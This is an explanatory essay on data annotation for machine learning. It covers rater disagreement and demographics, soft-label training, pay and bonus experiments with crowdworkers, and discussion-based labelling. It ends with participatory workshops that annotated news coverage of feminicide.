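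In the same analysis, demographic categories added little once the rater was known. A statistical model that used only the identities of the rater and the conversation accounted for about 59 per cent of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the stage of data collection raised this to about 60 per cent. Homan and colleagues caution against judging their models by such percentages alone, and other measures of fit improved when the models included combinations of categories.

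*GRASP* (2023) proposes a more direct test of whether a group has a shared view. It compares members' agreement with each other to their agreement with outsiders, then checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. In two datasets, it found systematic disagreements between some combined groups. A developer could use such a test to decide which kinds of annotator a project most needs to add.

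### Why groups predict individuals poorly

A difference between two groups' averages may help very little in predicting any one member's answer. Suppose 60 of 100 people in group A call a post toxic, and 50 of 100 in group B do. Someone guessing each person's answer without knowing their group does best by always guessing "toxic", which is right 110 times out of 200. Someone who knows the groups should still guess "toxic" for group A, which is right 60 times, and can guess either label for group B, which is right 50 times. The total is again 110, so the ten-point difference between the groups doesn't make the guesses any more accurate.

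The same difference can still change the final dataset. A majority vote of five people from group A would label the post toxic 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for group B. A requester can therefore have good reason to recruit from both groups, even though group membership barely helps predict how a particular recruit will label the post.

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a group's average describes each of its members. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters in practice by training models to predict whether each of 5,002 Americans would label an online comment toxic. The basic model had a separate component for each annotator, trained only on that person's labels. Annotators had supplied an average of about 22 labels each, and the researchers held back roughly a quarter of these for testing.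 A second version added a component for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. In a third, the researchers kept the group components but assigned annotators to groups at random.

Real groups did no better than random ones. The three versions of the model scored 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6 out of 100 for men, and 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 for women. No difference was statistically significant for any group. But the basic model already had examples of each person's labelling, which might have made group membership redundant. The definition of toxicity was also broad, and groups may differ more over posts that attack them. The result did not show whether demographics would help when the model had no examples of a person's labelling.

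Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, answered that question with 2,614 American annotators and five tasks: rating texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict individual ratings. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

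When the researchers tested the model on new texts labelled by annotators it had seen in training, demographics helped a little and ID numbers helped much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. For annotators who had not appeared in training, neither demographics nor ID numbers noticeably improved the results over using the text alone.

Demographics had helped with familiar annotators mainly because some people had a unique combination of traits. If only one annotator is an Asian woman in her sixties with a doctorate, those traits identify her as surely as an ID number does, so the model can learn her habits. Demographics gave no consistent benefit for people whose combination was common.

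This is strong evidence against the popular shortcut of asking a chatbot to answer as "a 40-year-old Hispanic woman" instead of recruiting one. It does not rule out every use of demographics. All the annotators lived in the United States, the four traits leave out politics and attitudes, and the model is small by 2026 standards. Orlikowski and colleagues also acknowledge that Eve Fleisig and colleagues found in 2023 that demographics improved predictions more than ID numbers did. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that disagreement often reflects social perspective on subjects like toxicity, but that demographics do not consistently explain it on less sensitive tasks, like judging word similarity.

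A 2025 competition gave further evidence that annotators' past labels are more informative than their demographics. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) reports that 15 teams built systems to predict disagreements about sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and logical inference. The winning team showed a language model earlier labels by the same annotator, which produced large gains on every dataset, while demographics had a negligible effect. Another team, using a smaller model, did benefit from information about nationality and ethnicity.

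Even with an annotator's past labels, systems could not always predict that person's new labels well. For irony, which 506 annotators had labelled in nine languages, only the winning system was significantly better than always guessing the most common label, with 28.9 per cent of its predictions wrong, compared with 31.6 per cent for guessing. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether the systems would work for new people. Two datasets included annotators' written reasons for their labels. All three leading systems used these explanations, which improved the predictions, so a requester who collects only labels loses useful information.

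### Training on disagreement

The simplest way to preserve disagreement between annotators is to train on soft labels. If six out of ten annotators call a comment toxic, a soft label records 60 per cent toxic and 40 per cent not toxic, whereas a majority vote records only "toxic".

During training, a developer adjusts the model to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy. For each possible label, the calculation multiplies the share of annotators who chose it by the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, then adds up the results and reverses the sign:

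penalty = −Σ (share of annotators × log of model's probability).

With the majority label, a model that is 99 per cent sure the comment is toxic gets a penalty of 0.01, and a model that is 60 per cent sure gets 0.51. Training therefore pushes the model towards near-certainty, although four people in ten disagreed. With the soft label, the penalties are 1.85 and 0.67, and the penalty is lowest at 60 per cent.

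Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two methods on sentence pairs, polite and impolite messages, and hard-to-recognise photographs. Soft labels raised accuracy on the sentence pairs from 51.8 to 55.3 per cent but made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two datasets. They also brought the models' probabilities closer to the spread of human answers on all three. The abstract gives an average improvement of 32 per cent, but the improvements on the individual datasets are 13, 16 and 32 per cent, which average about 20. The researchers chose data with a lot of disagreement and trained small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to chatbots.

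Another method, described in *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), keeps individual labels intact and draws one at random from the annotators' answers each time the model goes through the data. Over many passes, the label drawn is "toxic" about six times in ten, so the average training target is the same as with a soft label. A developer can also treat each annotator's label as a separate training example. According to *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), this method and soft labels both outperformed more complex methods in a large 2025 comparison.

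Developers who want to represent groups can instead store one majority label for each group. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) contrasts this with keeping several labels from each group. Storing a single label per group preserves differences between, say, younger and older annotators, but treats everyone within a group as interchangeable. Orlikowski and colleagues' results make that assumption hard to defend.

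Keeping every label has drawbacks too. With a budget of 1,000 labels, a developer can label 1,000 items once or 100 items ten times. Detailed records can also make annotators identifiable. Homan and colleagues merged four Middle Eastern or North African raters into an "Other" category to protect their anonymity, but this made that group's views impossible to study.

A soft label also cannot show why people disagreed. If one annotator in ten clicks at random, the result may look like a sincere minority view. Filtering out careless workers is risky for the same reason. Homan and colleagues treated unusually frequent disagreement with others as one sign of an unreliable rater. They inspected each case by hand before removing anyone, but an automatic filter could easily exclude the one local annotator who understands the threat. In that example, a soft label would at least record her answer as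 20 per cent of the total.

A platform must also decide whether to remove a post that 60 per cent of people find toxic, leave it up or ask a moderator. A more accurate percentage doesn't determine which choice is right.

### Where labels are interchangeable

Annotators are roughly interchangeable when competent people nearly always agree and anyone with the instructions can see what the item shows. This was true of finding the meaning of "president", and it is usually true of transcribing clear speech and drawing boxes around cars. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that the original labels for a standard set of handwritten digits were already highly reliable. For deliberately ambiguous digits, soft labels produced accuracy 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points higher than corrected majority labels did. A majority vote can therefore suit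 most items in a task but not the ambiguous ones.

Treating annotators as interchangeable is a poor approximation for toxicity, chatbot safety, politeness and sarcasm, where careful people disagree. It is worse for items that need local or professional knowledge, because the majority may be confidently wrong. A soft label, which records the spread of annotators' answers, doesn't fix that if the annotators lack the knowledge, so the requester has to find someone who has it.

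A requester can test whether annotators are interchangeable on a task by collecting perhaps 20 labels for each of 100 items before ordering the rest. If nearly everyone agrees, one or two labels per item are enough. If the same people repeatedly differ in the same direction, they probably hold different views, and the requester should keep their labels separate. Scattered disagreement suggests slips or unclear instructions. Discussion between annotators may resolve it, unless they dispute the categories themselves.

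High agreement among annotators in such a test is reassuring only if the group includes people who would notice a mistake, because twenty annotators unfamiliar with a place would probably all mistake a local threat for a joke.

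## Experiments with pay, training and discussion

A requester who is unhappy with a set of labels can buy more labels, look for different people, or treat the current annotators better by paying them more, explaining the task properly or letting them discuss hard cases. Most experiments with these improvements ran on Mechanical Turk and lasted minutes or hours. Higher pay improved results on some tasks but not on others. Clear instructions and discussion sometimes helped more than higher pay.

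### Higher pay and bonuses

In the best-known result, from 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that higher pay led workers to do more tasks but not to do them better. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction* describes what appears to be one of their tasks, sorting traffic-camera pictures taken two seconds apart into the right order. The magazine calls the extra money a bonus for accuracy, but Mason and Watts seem to have paid a fixed amount for each finished task. Under that arrangement, a worker earns more by starting the next task than by rechecking the last one. Mason and Watts suggested another reason why higher pay did not improve the work, which is that workers who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than the others.

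Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, studied when money helps. They paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article containing 20 spelling mistakes. Some could earn another dollar by finding at least 75 per cent of the mistakes that other workers found. Others got the extra dollar whatever they found, and the rest were told nothing about extra money. Workers offered either kind of extra pay found about 1.3 more mistakes on average than the rest. Because not everyone earned the conditional bonus, workers offered it cost an average of $0.97 each, compared with $1.50 for those guaranteed the extra dollar.

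Half of the workers were also told that they would get their basic pay if they found at least one mistake. When there was no bonus, workers with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes. Workers without it probably tried harder because they feared rejection, so protecting workers from rejection may reduce their effort. But the guarantee made no significant difference when workers could earn a conditional bonus, so requesters may be able to guarantee basic pay and use a bonus to reward careful work. Telling workers that finding one mistake was enough may also have suggested a low standard, and basic pay could be guaranteed without suggesting this.

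A bonus of five cents had little or no effect, but workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar on offer. Small bonuses may explain why some earlier trials found no effect, since one had offered 3 cents on top of 30. A target of 25 per cent of the mistakes worked about as well as 75 per cent, but a target of 100 per cent brought no significant improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

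The effect of pay also depended on the task. When workers had to say whether pairs of pictures were identical, raising basic pay from $0.50 to $1.50 improved their accuracy, and a conditional bonus improved it further. Bonuses made no significant difference to transcribing handwriting or accented speech. Workers already transcribed 95 per cent of the handwriting correctly, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75 per cent of the spoken words right, but those who spent longer did no better, since extra effort usually doesn't help someone make out a word in an unfamiliar accent.

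Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses help when workers can do better by trying harder. In the proofreading task, workers found 0.42 more mistakes for each extra minute they spent. Ho and colleagues recommend that requesters run a small pilot and compare time spent with accuracy before offering a bonus. The advice is sensible but rests on a pattern across only four tasks.

A newer trial, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), doesn't fit the pattern well. Its 2,784 participants extracted greenhouse gas figures from company reports with the help of AI suggestions of varying quality. Common performance incentives had no effect, even though checking a figure against a report looks like a task where more effort should improve results. Participants were less likely to correct the AI when a correction took extra work, and their attitudes to AI predicted their success better than demographics did. Its task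 is closer than proofreading to what many data workers now do, so the trial is a reason to be cautious about relying on bonuses.

A requester also needs a way to decide who has earned a bonus. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study hidden check questions for people who compare chatbot answers. They conclude that these questions should have very certain answers and look like the rest of the task. Such questions can catch inattention, but many comparisons have no certain answer.

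Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) find in *How Humans Help LLMs* that expert checks work poorly here because annotators' preferences differ. They propose checking whether each annotator's own answers are consistent with one another. This is fairer to someone with a minority view than a bonus for agreeing with the majority, but it may still reward an annotator who always picks the longer answer without reading either.

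### Clear instructions compared with a bonus

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested pay and instructions together. They recruited 307 people through Prolific, a platform for research participants, to label 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free for wheelchair users or not. One group got detailed rules about steps, kerbs and ramps, another got a less complete version, and a third learned only that wheelchair users must be able to enter without help. Half of the annotators could earn £3 on top of the basic £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

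Annotators with the detailed rules were right 85.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for those with the incomplete rules and 74.9 per cent for those with the vague instruction. The bonus made much less difference. Annotators who could earn it were right 80.1 per cent of the time, compared with 78.2 per cent for the rest. Those who had the detailed rules and could earn the bonus did best, at 86.7 per cent.

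Part of the rules' advantage comes from how the test was scored. One of the researchers had labelled the photographs using the detailed rules, which required every ramp to have a handrail. Annotators given the vague instruction were therefore counted as wrong if they accepted a ramp without one, though some wheelchair users might agree with them. The experiment shows that rules help annotators give the answer the requester wants, which is useful only if the requester's definition is good.

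Clear rules can also affect what annotators earn, because an annotator can lose a bonus when the requester explains the task badly. Someone who is right 75 per cent of the time, about the average with the vague instruction, has a 53 per cent chance of getting at least eight out of ten right and earning the bonus. At 86.7 per cent accuracy, the chance is 86 per cent.

But annotators with the detailed rules took longer, spending 2.95 seconds on each picture, compared with 2.56 seconds for those with the vague instruction. At a fixed price per picture, their hourly pay would be 13 per cent lower. They still seemed to prefer the rules, since 56 per cent said the instructions had helped a lot, compared with 43 per cent in the other group.

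In *Better pay, clearer guidance* (2025), the same researchers argue that AI developers have an economic incentive to invest in both pay and instructions. Their experiment supports this much more strongly for instructions than for pay. A developer could write the rules once and use them for millions of pictures, whereas the bonus, worth up to two thirds of basic pay, improved accuracy by about two percentage points.

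### Fair pay when the labels stay the same

Data workers give up their time, which is a reason to raise their pay even when the labels don't improve. That applies to the workers who transcribed accented speech as well as to the proofreaders, although higher pay improved only the proofreaders' work. Employers normally pay cleaners the minimum wage without first testing whether it makes floors cleaner. Data workers' acceptance of low pay is also weak evidence that it is fair, because Dube and colleagues' estimates for Mechanical Turk suggest that few workers leave when a requester pays less.

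Some research rules already treat fair pay as an obligation. The code of ethics of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, says that data workers should receive at least the minimum wage "in the country of the data collector" (reproduced in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, 2026). The rule applies whether or not higher pay improves the data. It is unclear whether "data collector" means the researcher or the worker, and for an American team hiring people in Kenya the two readings give very different minimum wages. *Same Words, Different Judgments* paid its 106 participants $12 an hour. In 2015, Ho and colleagues set basic pay at about $6 an hour, below the US federal minimum.

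The strongest practical objection to raising pay is that some budgets are fixed. A student with $1,000 who raises pay from $5 to $10 an hour can buy 100 hours of work instead of 200, so some workers lose income. The objection applies less to a company that would still profit from the data at the higher price. Academe Blog's *Academia and the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research* (2021) rejects a boycott of Mechanical Turk because it would similarly hurt people who depended on the income, and asks researchers to pay more instead. Its authors built a website where researchers could publicly pledge a minimum hourly wage. Most academics in their surveys said they would be willing to make such a pledge, though keeping it would be harder.

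People who want to pay fairly may disagree about how. Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022) point out that a flat price per task can count as fair on one definition. But if a task pays 10 cents, someone who takes 20 seconds earns $18 an hour and someone who takes a minute earns $6. Lim, Larson and colleagues, in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, tested time limits as a way to even out hourly pay in image labelling, and found that accuracy fell only slightly as viewing time shrank. Time limits make slower people hurry, though, which could exclude some disabled workers. Paying for a realistic amount of time would avoid that.

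Outsiders can rarely check what requesters pay. Macsim (2026), a thesis on incentives for crowdworkers, finds that academic papers and dataset documentation disclose very little about pay. The experiments were too short to show whether better pay keeps skilled annotators in the job. A trial at Sama, an outsourcing firm, measured workers' earnings but not the quality of their labels.

### Annotators who exchange reasons

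In a majority vote, the only annotator who understands an item has no chance to explain it to the others. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) gave Mechanical Turk workers that chance. Workers had to decide whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a certain place. The rules were harder than they sound. For example, a country's president counted as having lived there, but someone who only worked in a city did not. The researchers chose sentences that earlier workers had often got wrong.

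Workers went through three steps:

1. They gave an answer.
2. They wrote a reason for it.
3. They read another worker's argument for the opposite answer and decided whether to change their own.

The 116 workers who gave an answer, wrote a reason for it and read a counter-argument were right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the 51 workers who only gave an answer. Writing a reason may account for more than half of the gain, because the first group was already right 66 per cent of the time before reading any counter-argument.

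Bad arguments could also persuade workers. In an early version, almost as many abandoned a correct answer as corrected a wrong one. Drapeau and colleagues responded by selecting workers whose written reasons scored as more complex on a readability test, and these workers reached 78 per cent. This filter could easily exclude a careful annotator who writes plainly or in a second language.

The extra steps raised the median time for 20 sentences from 15 minutes to 25. To account for the added cost, Drapeau and colleagues simulated spending the same amount per question, up to $1.20, on argument and on ordinary labels. The full system, including the filter, was 84 per cent accurate, compared with 58 per cent for simple majority voting and 64 per cent for votes weighted by each worker's estimated accuracy. Buying more than three or four votes hardly helped, because the majority was often still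 wrong.

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the written counter-argument with a live chat between two workers who had given different answers. They argued until they agreed or one ended the conversation. Workers first had to pass a test on the rules and practise recognising a good argument, because in early trials many discussions failed when one or both workers had not understood the task. The readability filter from MicroTalk had little effect in those trials.

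On 23 difficult sentences of the same kind, live discussion raised workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for a single written counter-argument. Only 38 workers took part in the live discussions and 12 in the comparison. Another 12 workers did word puzzles with about seven to ten possible answers each, and discussion raised their accuracy from 66.7 to 98.8 per cent. The puzzles suited discussion unusually well because the researchers had made sure each had one best answer that a good argument could establish.

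A live discussion about a sentence took an average of 225 seconds of a worker's time, including waiting for replies, while reconsidering after a written argument took 14 seconds. The two workers in a discussion earned 50 cents each, and the same dollar would have bought 20 ordinary answers at 5 cents each. Those 20 answers are poor value if most workers misread the rule, but they may be better value for ordinary training data, where a model can learn from many slightly unreliable labels. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping discussion for difficult test sets and important decisions.

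In early trials, many workers said they understood the task better after discussing it. On later questions of the *Cicero* sentence task, workers who had discussed were right 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent for those who had not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### When discussion settles a disagreement

The MicroTalk and Cicero experiments used questions with a correct answer. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) also included a question that often has none, whether a product review is sarcastic. The 316 Mechanical Turk workers judged either that question or sentences about where people had lived or died. The researchers formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. Members exchanged reasons in a chat, then each chose a final answer without seeing the others' choices. They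 could also call the case "irresolvable".

Workers' labels improved after discussion for sentences with an expert answer. They did not improve in two small comparison groups, where workers reconsidered alone or only learned that others disagreed, so the conversation itself seems to have helped. Workers reported changing their minds when someone pointed out a detail they had overlooked or an assumption that the sentence didn't support.

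Groups were less likely to agree when members thought that the category was vague, the evidence was contradictory or the answer was a matter of taste. One worker wrote, "I think it depends on how people view sarcasm." Pressing such a group to agree would only hide a real difference. When members thought a case needed more expertise, groups that agreed were more likely to be wrong. Discussion can spread one member's knowledge, but if nobody in the group has the knowledge needed, discussion may only make them more confident.

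Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that their method discouraged groupthink, the tendency to go along with a majority. Groups split two to one settled on the majority's answer about half the time. But the remaining cases include groups that never agreed, so this does not show that dissenters persuaded the others as often as they gave in. The researchers also offered 50 cents when everyone in a group chose the correct answer, which gave members a reason to agree.

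A GlobalLogic rater complained of bullying. Requesters can reduce the risk of this by recording everyone's answer before the discussion, collecting final answers privately and accepting that some cases will stay unresolved. If they keep the original labels, they can also see later who changed their mind.

Discussing an answer takes more work than clicking on one, but the researchers did not pay much for it. Chen and colleagues aimed for about $7 an hour. Schaekermann and colleagues paid about $6 to workers who came back at the start of each of four consecutive hours, and 78 per cent of the workers completed all four stages.

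### Experts treated as data collectors

Discussion draws on what annotators know only if someone invites them to share it. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022), in *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, interviewed 68 AI developers building systems for places with few resources. The developers relied on experts such as farmers and radiologists, but treated them as data collectors and gave them repetitive, standardised tasks. When the data was poor, developers blamed the experts, whom they saw as lazy, corrupt or unwilling to follow instructions, and tried to discipline them.

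Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan call this deskilling, because the job no longer uses the expert's skill. Suppose a farmer has to photograph diseased leaves for an app but knows the disease shows first on the stem. If the app accepts only pictures of leaves, the farmer can't record early cases. A developer who later finds them missing may decide the farmer was careless.

The interviews are good evidence of how developers regarded experts, but they did not include the experts' side. Some data collectors may really have been careless. The study also didn't compare data from experts who only followed instructions with data from experts who helped design the task, so it can't show how much involving experts in the design would improve the data.

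For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Sambasivan and other researchers interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States. They found that building models brought more prestige than preparing data, and that 92 per cent had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with the data causes trouble much later. The low standing of data work also affects annotators' careers. *Whose AI Dream?*, based on interviews with 25 annotators in India as well as industry experts and AI practitioners, found that annotators hoped for a career and a part in building AI, but other people's priorities dictated their work.

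These studies predate the boom in expert marketplaces, where a lawyer who writes a scoring rubric has much more influence than a farmer who takes photographs. But the marketplaces recruit mainly people with degrees and professional careers. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of 112 publications about machine learning systems, found that developers rarely sought knowledge gained outside formal education and certification. Developers often left "expert" undefined and tended to use experts for their textbook knowledge, for example by having them annotate data. A farmer with 30 years' experience and no diploma is therefore still likely to be treated as a data collector.

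| Lever | Best evidence | Effect on data quality | Effect on workers | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher fixed pay | Proofreading and picture comparison (Ho and colleagues) | About 1.3 more of 20 spelling mistakes found; Mason and Watts found no gain in their tasks | More income for the same task | Whether skilled annotators stay longer |
| Performance bonus | Four tasks (Ho and colleagues); checking AI suggestions (*Bias in the Loop*) | Helped in two of the four tasks; no effect when checking AI suggestions | Extra income for some, with the risk of missing the target | How to reward good work when no answer is clearly right |
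| Clear instructions | 307 annotators labelling entrances (Laux and colleagues) | Accuracy of 85.6 per cent, against 74.9 per cent with a vague instruction | More helpful, but slower to apply | Whether the requester's rules are right |
| Discussion | Small experiments on difficult sentences (Drapeau and colleagues; Chen and colleagues) | Gains of 12 to 17 percentage points | A chance to explain an answer, but more time and possible pressure to agree | Larger trials, and tasks with several valid answers |
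| Use of experts' knowledge | 68 interviews with developers (Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan) | Not measured | Repetitive work and blame when experts only collect data | A comparison with experts who help design the task |

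## Annotation workshops on news about the killing of women

For *Reimagining Data Work*, Yujia Gao of Brown University and five other researchers let people who knew the subject change the annotation task. The farmers and radiologists in Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan's study had supplied data for tasks that developers had already designed. Gao and her colleagues held online workshops in which activists, journalists and academics labelled news reports about feminicide, the gender-related killing of women and girls, and discussed whether the labels made sense. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries took part.

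The researchers wanted to know whether software could help journalists report these killings more responsibly. News reports often blame a woman for her own murder or present it as an isolated event. A model that recognised these patterns could warn an editor before publication, or help activists hold a newspaper to account. It would need examples of good and bad reporting, so the team began by building a labelled collection of articles. They left participants to discuss whether anyone should build the model.

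Five of the six researchers had worked together for five years on Data Against Feminicide, which supports activists who record these killings. The activists often rely on news reports because governments neglect to count the deaths. *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) describes how such activists helped design earlier datasets and models. Gao's team could therefore invite people from a network that already knew most of the researchers, which few buyers of annotation can do.

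### Data feminism and the ethics of care

The researchers took several principles from *Data Feminism*, a 2020 book that team member Catherine D'Ignazio wrote with Lauren Klein. The book applies feminist thinking about unequal power to data science. *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) lists the book's seven principles. The three that guided the workshops most directly are to consider context, embrace pluralism and make labour visible. The other four are to analyse power, challenge power, question binary categories and hierarchies, and take emotion and bodily experience seriously.

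Responsible Data's *The Seven Principles of Data Feminism* explains that considering context means treating data as the product of unequal social relations. Making labour visible means recognising and valuing everyone whose work goes into the data. Embracing pluralism means combining several perspectives and prioritising local, Indigenous and experiential knowledge, whereas a majority vote gives local knowledge no priority.

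The team also drew on the ethics of care, a branch of feminist philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another, to look after people who were reading about murders. The first workshop closed with a tribute to victims and survivors and a breathing exercise. During the later annotation, the researchers encouraged people to take breaks and held a weekly video call for discussing articles or personal problems. They also added their own principle, collective dialogue, based on the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire's view that people learn by exchanging knowledge, not just by receiving it from an expert.

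### What participants changed

Fifty people attended the first workshop, which ran in English, Spanish and Portuguese in December 2024. After short talks on how AI developers use annotated data, participants split into groups of five to ten people who shared a language. Each person labelled one to three articles, and the group then compared results.

The researchers had drafted a taxonomy in English from existing guidelines for journalists and translated it. Its good practices included using active verbs that make the killer's responsibility clear ("he killed his wife") and giving details of a helpline. Its bad practices included blaming the victim and quoting a neighbour who calls the killer a good father. Annotators could also mark "other good practices" not on the list.

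Participants noticed things the researchers had not. Facilitators demonstrated the software with an article they had already labelled, and in one group participants found six more problems in it. Others pointed out that a photograph can excuse or sensationalise a killing as much as the text can, so the researchers added images to the task. They also added a label for passive phrasing that excuses the perpetrator, such as "she was killed", which leaves out the man who killed her. Participants said such phrasing was common in Spanish-language news.

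Translation caused one problem. The English taxonomy gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language. In Spanish this became "crimen pasional", or crime of passion, an expression long used to excuse or justify the killing of women. An English speaker might therefore label the phrase as sensational, while a Spanish speaker might label its translation as excusing the killer. An agreement test would count this as an annotator's mistake, although both had read the words correctly.

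### Why one taxonomy could not fit every place

Translation alone could not fix the taxonomy, because practices such as naming victims have different meanings across cultures. Some news organisations publish a woman's name to honour her memory and remind readers that she was a person. Korean media usually leave it out to protect her privacy and her family's. For Apache people and Aboriginal groups in Australia, naming the dead breaks a taboo and is deeply disrespectful.

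If the taxonomy listed naming the victim as good practice, a model trained on it could mark down a Korean newspaper for respecting a family's privacy. Listing it as bad practice would penalise newspapers that name women out of respect. Dropping the label would avoid both mistakes, but the model would then not assess a choice that matters in all of these places.

Participants disagreed about whether reports should give the exact location of a crime, partly because jurisdictions document crimes differently. A vote would not have settled such disagreements fairly. Spanish speakers made up 60 per cent of the first workshop and Portuguese speakers 8 per cent, or about four people, so the Spanish speakers would have won any vote that divided participants by language.

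The researchers gave up on a single taxonomy and held separate workshops in Spanish (May 2025, about 30 people) and English (July, 14 people). They call this "bounding" context, which means limiting a task to places or subjects that its annotators know well enough to interpret together. Within those limits, they looked for a "tactical consensus", an agreement on categories for a particular purpose. For example, people who want to warn editors about victim-blaming can agree on which phrases to flag without agreeing on everything that makes journalism good. They can also revise the list when a new article doesn't fit.

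Participants suggested recent articles from their own regions and discussed them in groups of three to five, mostly with people from nearby. The Mexican group read a report that repeatedly described the victim as an escort. It first called the perpetrator a client and later a "banquero", or banker, which suggests a powerful man. One participant observed that his prestige grew as hers declined. The draft taxonomy could not capture this contrast, so the group proposed labelling how a report describes the perpetrator's occupation and status.

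A Caribbean group discussed a Cuban report that a man had killed a young woman with "several machete blows" in a batey, a poor community. One participant had labelled this detail as sensationalism. Another argued that linking the weapon to a poor place also presents its residents as violent. The first participant agreed and said the taxonomy's definition of "othering" should cover such cases. Unlike in the *Cicero* experiment, where discussion could change only a worker's answer, discussion here also changed the category.

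The European group in the English workshop thought one trial report described a murder in too much detail. But one participant said some of the details had helped reveal a pattern of coercive control. The group decided that the label for sensational language covered a report's tone, and that the taxonomy needed another label for the amount of detail.

On the whole, the English workshop reached less agreement than the Spanish one. Its participants lived as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and most spoke English as a second language. They discussed terms such as "honour killing" and "dowry death" but had too little shared background to settle on categories. An Egyptian participant warned that English-language reports from the region are usually more progressive than Arabic ones because younger journalists write them for Western readers, so a collection of English articles would give a misleading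 picture of the Egyptian press. The Spanish workshop worked better largely because most participants came from Latin America and shared a background as well as a language.

### Several levels of involvement

After the workshops, 28 people labelled articles on their own, 18 in Spanish and 10 in English. They each labelled between one and 60 articles, 15.5 on average. That makes about 434 annotations, though there may be fewer different articles if several people labelled the same ones.

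Annotators could ask questions in a group chat and propose changes to the taxonomy on a shared board. When they noticed that the collection had too few examples of responsible reporting, they looked for more. Workers on the platforms that Miceli and Posada studied, by contrast, had no say over which items they labelled. Two of the workshop annotators later offered to study the disagreements in the finished data and hold a discussion about them.

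Most of the 113 people who registered for the first workshop did not get this far. Gao and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, arguing that more participation is not always better, especially when the work involves reading about murders. They therefore let people suggest an article, join one discussion, lead a group or keep annotating for months, a range of options they call "multiple depths of dialogue". This is a sensible way to avoid demanding too much from volunteers, but some people may have left because they didn't have time.

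### Paying for more than output

The first workshop was unpaid. The researchers considered it an introduction to the project, and paying so many registrants would have been difficult for their universities. In 2025, participants received $60 for a preparatory meeting and a two-hour workshop, and those who also led a group received $100.

For the later annotation, everyone received $40, and people who labelled at least five articles received another $50 to $150. The published figures don't include the thresholds between those amounts, so the table is based on the assumption that labelling five articles earned the smallest supplement and labelling 60 earned the largest.

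| Articles labelled | Total pay | Pay per article |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $40.00 |
| 4 | $40 | $10.00 |
| 5 | $90 | $18.00 |
| 60 | $190 | $3.17 |

Someone who labelled one article earned nearly 13 times as much per article as someone who labelled 60. Gao and colleagues did not publish how long each article took to label. If each took 20 minutes, labelling 60 would take 20 hours and pay $9.50 an hour, or $19 an hour if each took 10 minutes.

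The researchers chose this scheme because they did not want to value people only by their output. Some annotators spent longer on each article, took part in more discussions or found the material more upsetting. A generous base payment recognises contributions that are not reflected in a count of articles. Paying nothing would have favoured people who could afford to volunteer, and might have encouraged the self-sacrifice that the researchers say is common in human rights activism.

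The annotators who read the most reports of murders were paid the least per report. Gao and colleagues could have kept the $40 base payment and added $5 per article. An annotator would then have earned $45 for labelling one article and $340 for labelling 60. Paying all 28 annotators this way would have cost about $3,290. They do not report how many people received each supplement, so it is unclear whether this would have cost more than their scheme.

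Annotators knew from the start that they would be paid, but not how much. The researchers considered asking them to help design the payment scheme but decided against it, because budgets and rules on international payments left little room for choice. It was reasonable to worry that the consultation would be token, but participants could still have helped decide how to divide a fixed budget. Anyone deciding whether to label 60 articles would also want to know the pay first.

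Some payments arrived late, and researchers sometimes had to advance the money. Feedback about pay was mostly positive, although the researchers acknowledge that unhappy participants may have kept quiet. Participants also wanted training, mentoring and public recognition, and the paper thanks them in its acknowledgements. These benefits could make the relationship less transactional, but they would not replace wages for someone who makes a living from annotation.

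### Community experts in Chicago

Gao and colleagues did not test whether their participants' knowledge changed the labels, but an earlier project at Columbia University compared the labels of insiders and outsiders. It used a method called Contextual Analysis of Social Media (CASM) to study tweets by young people connected with Chicago gangs. The researchers wanted to train software to detect aggression and grief, so that outreach workers could step in before a conflict turned violent. *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018) explains that they ruled out Mechanical Turk because its workers would lack local knowledge and because showing them the tweets could put the young people's privacy at risk.

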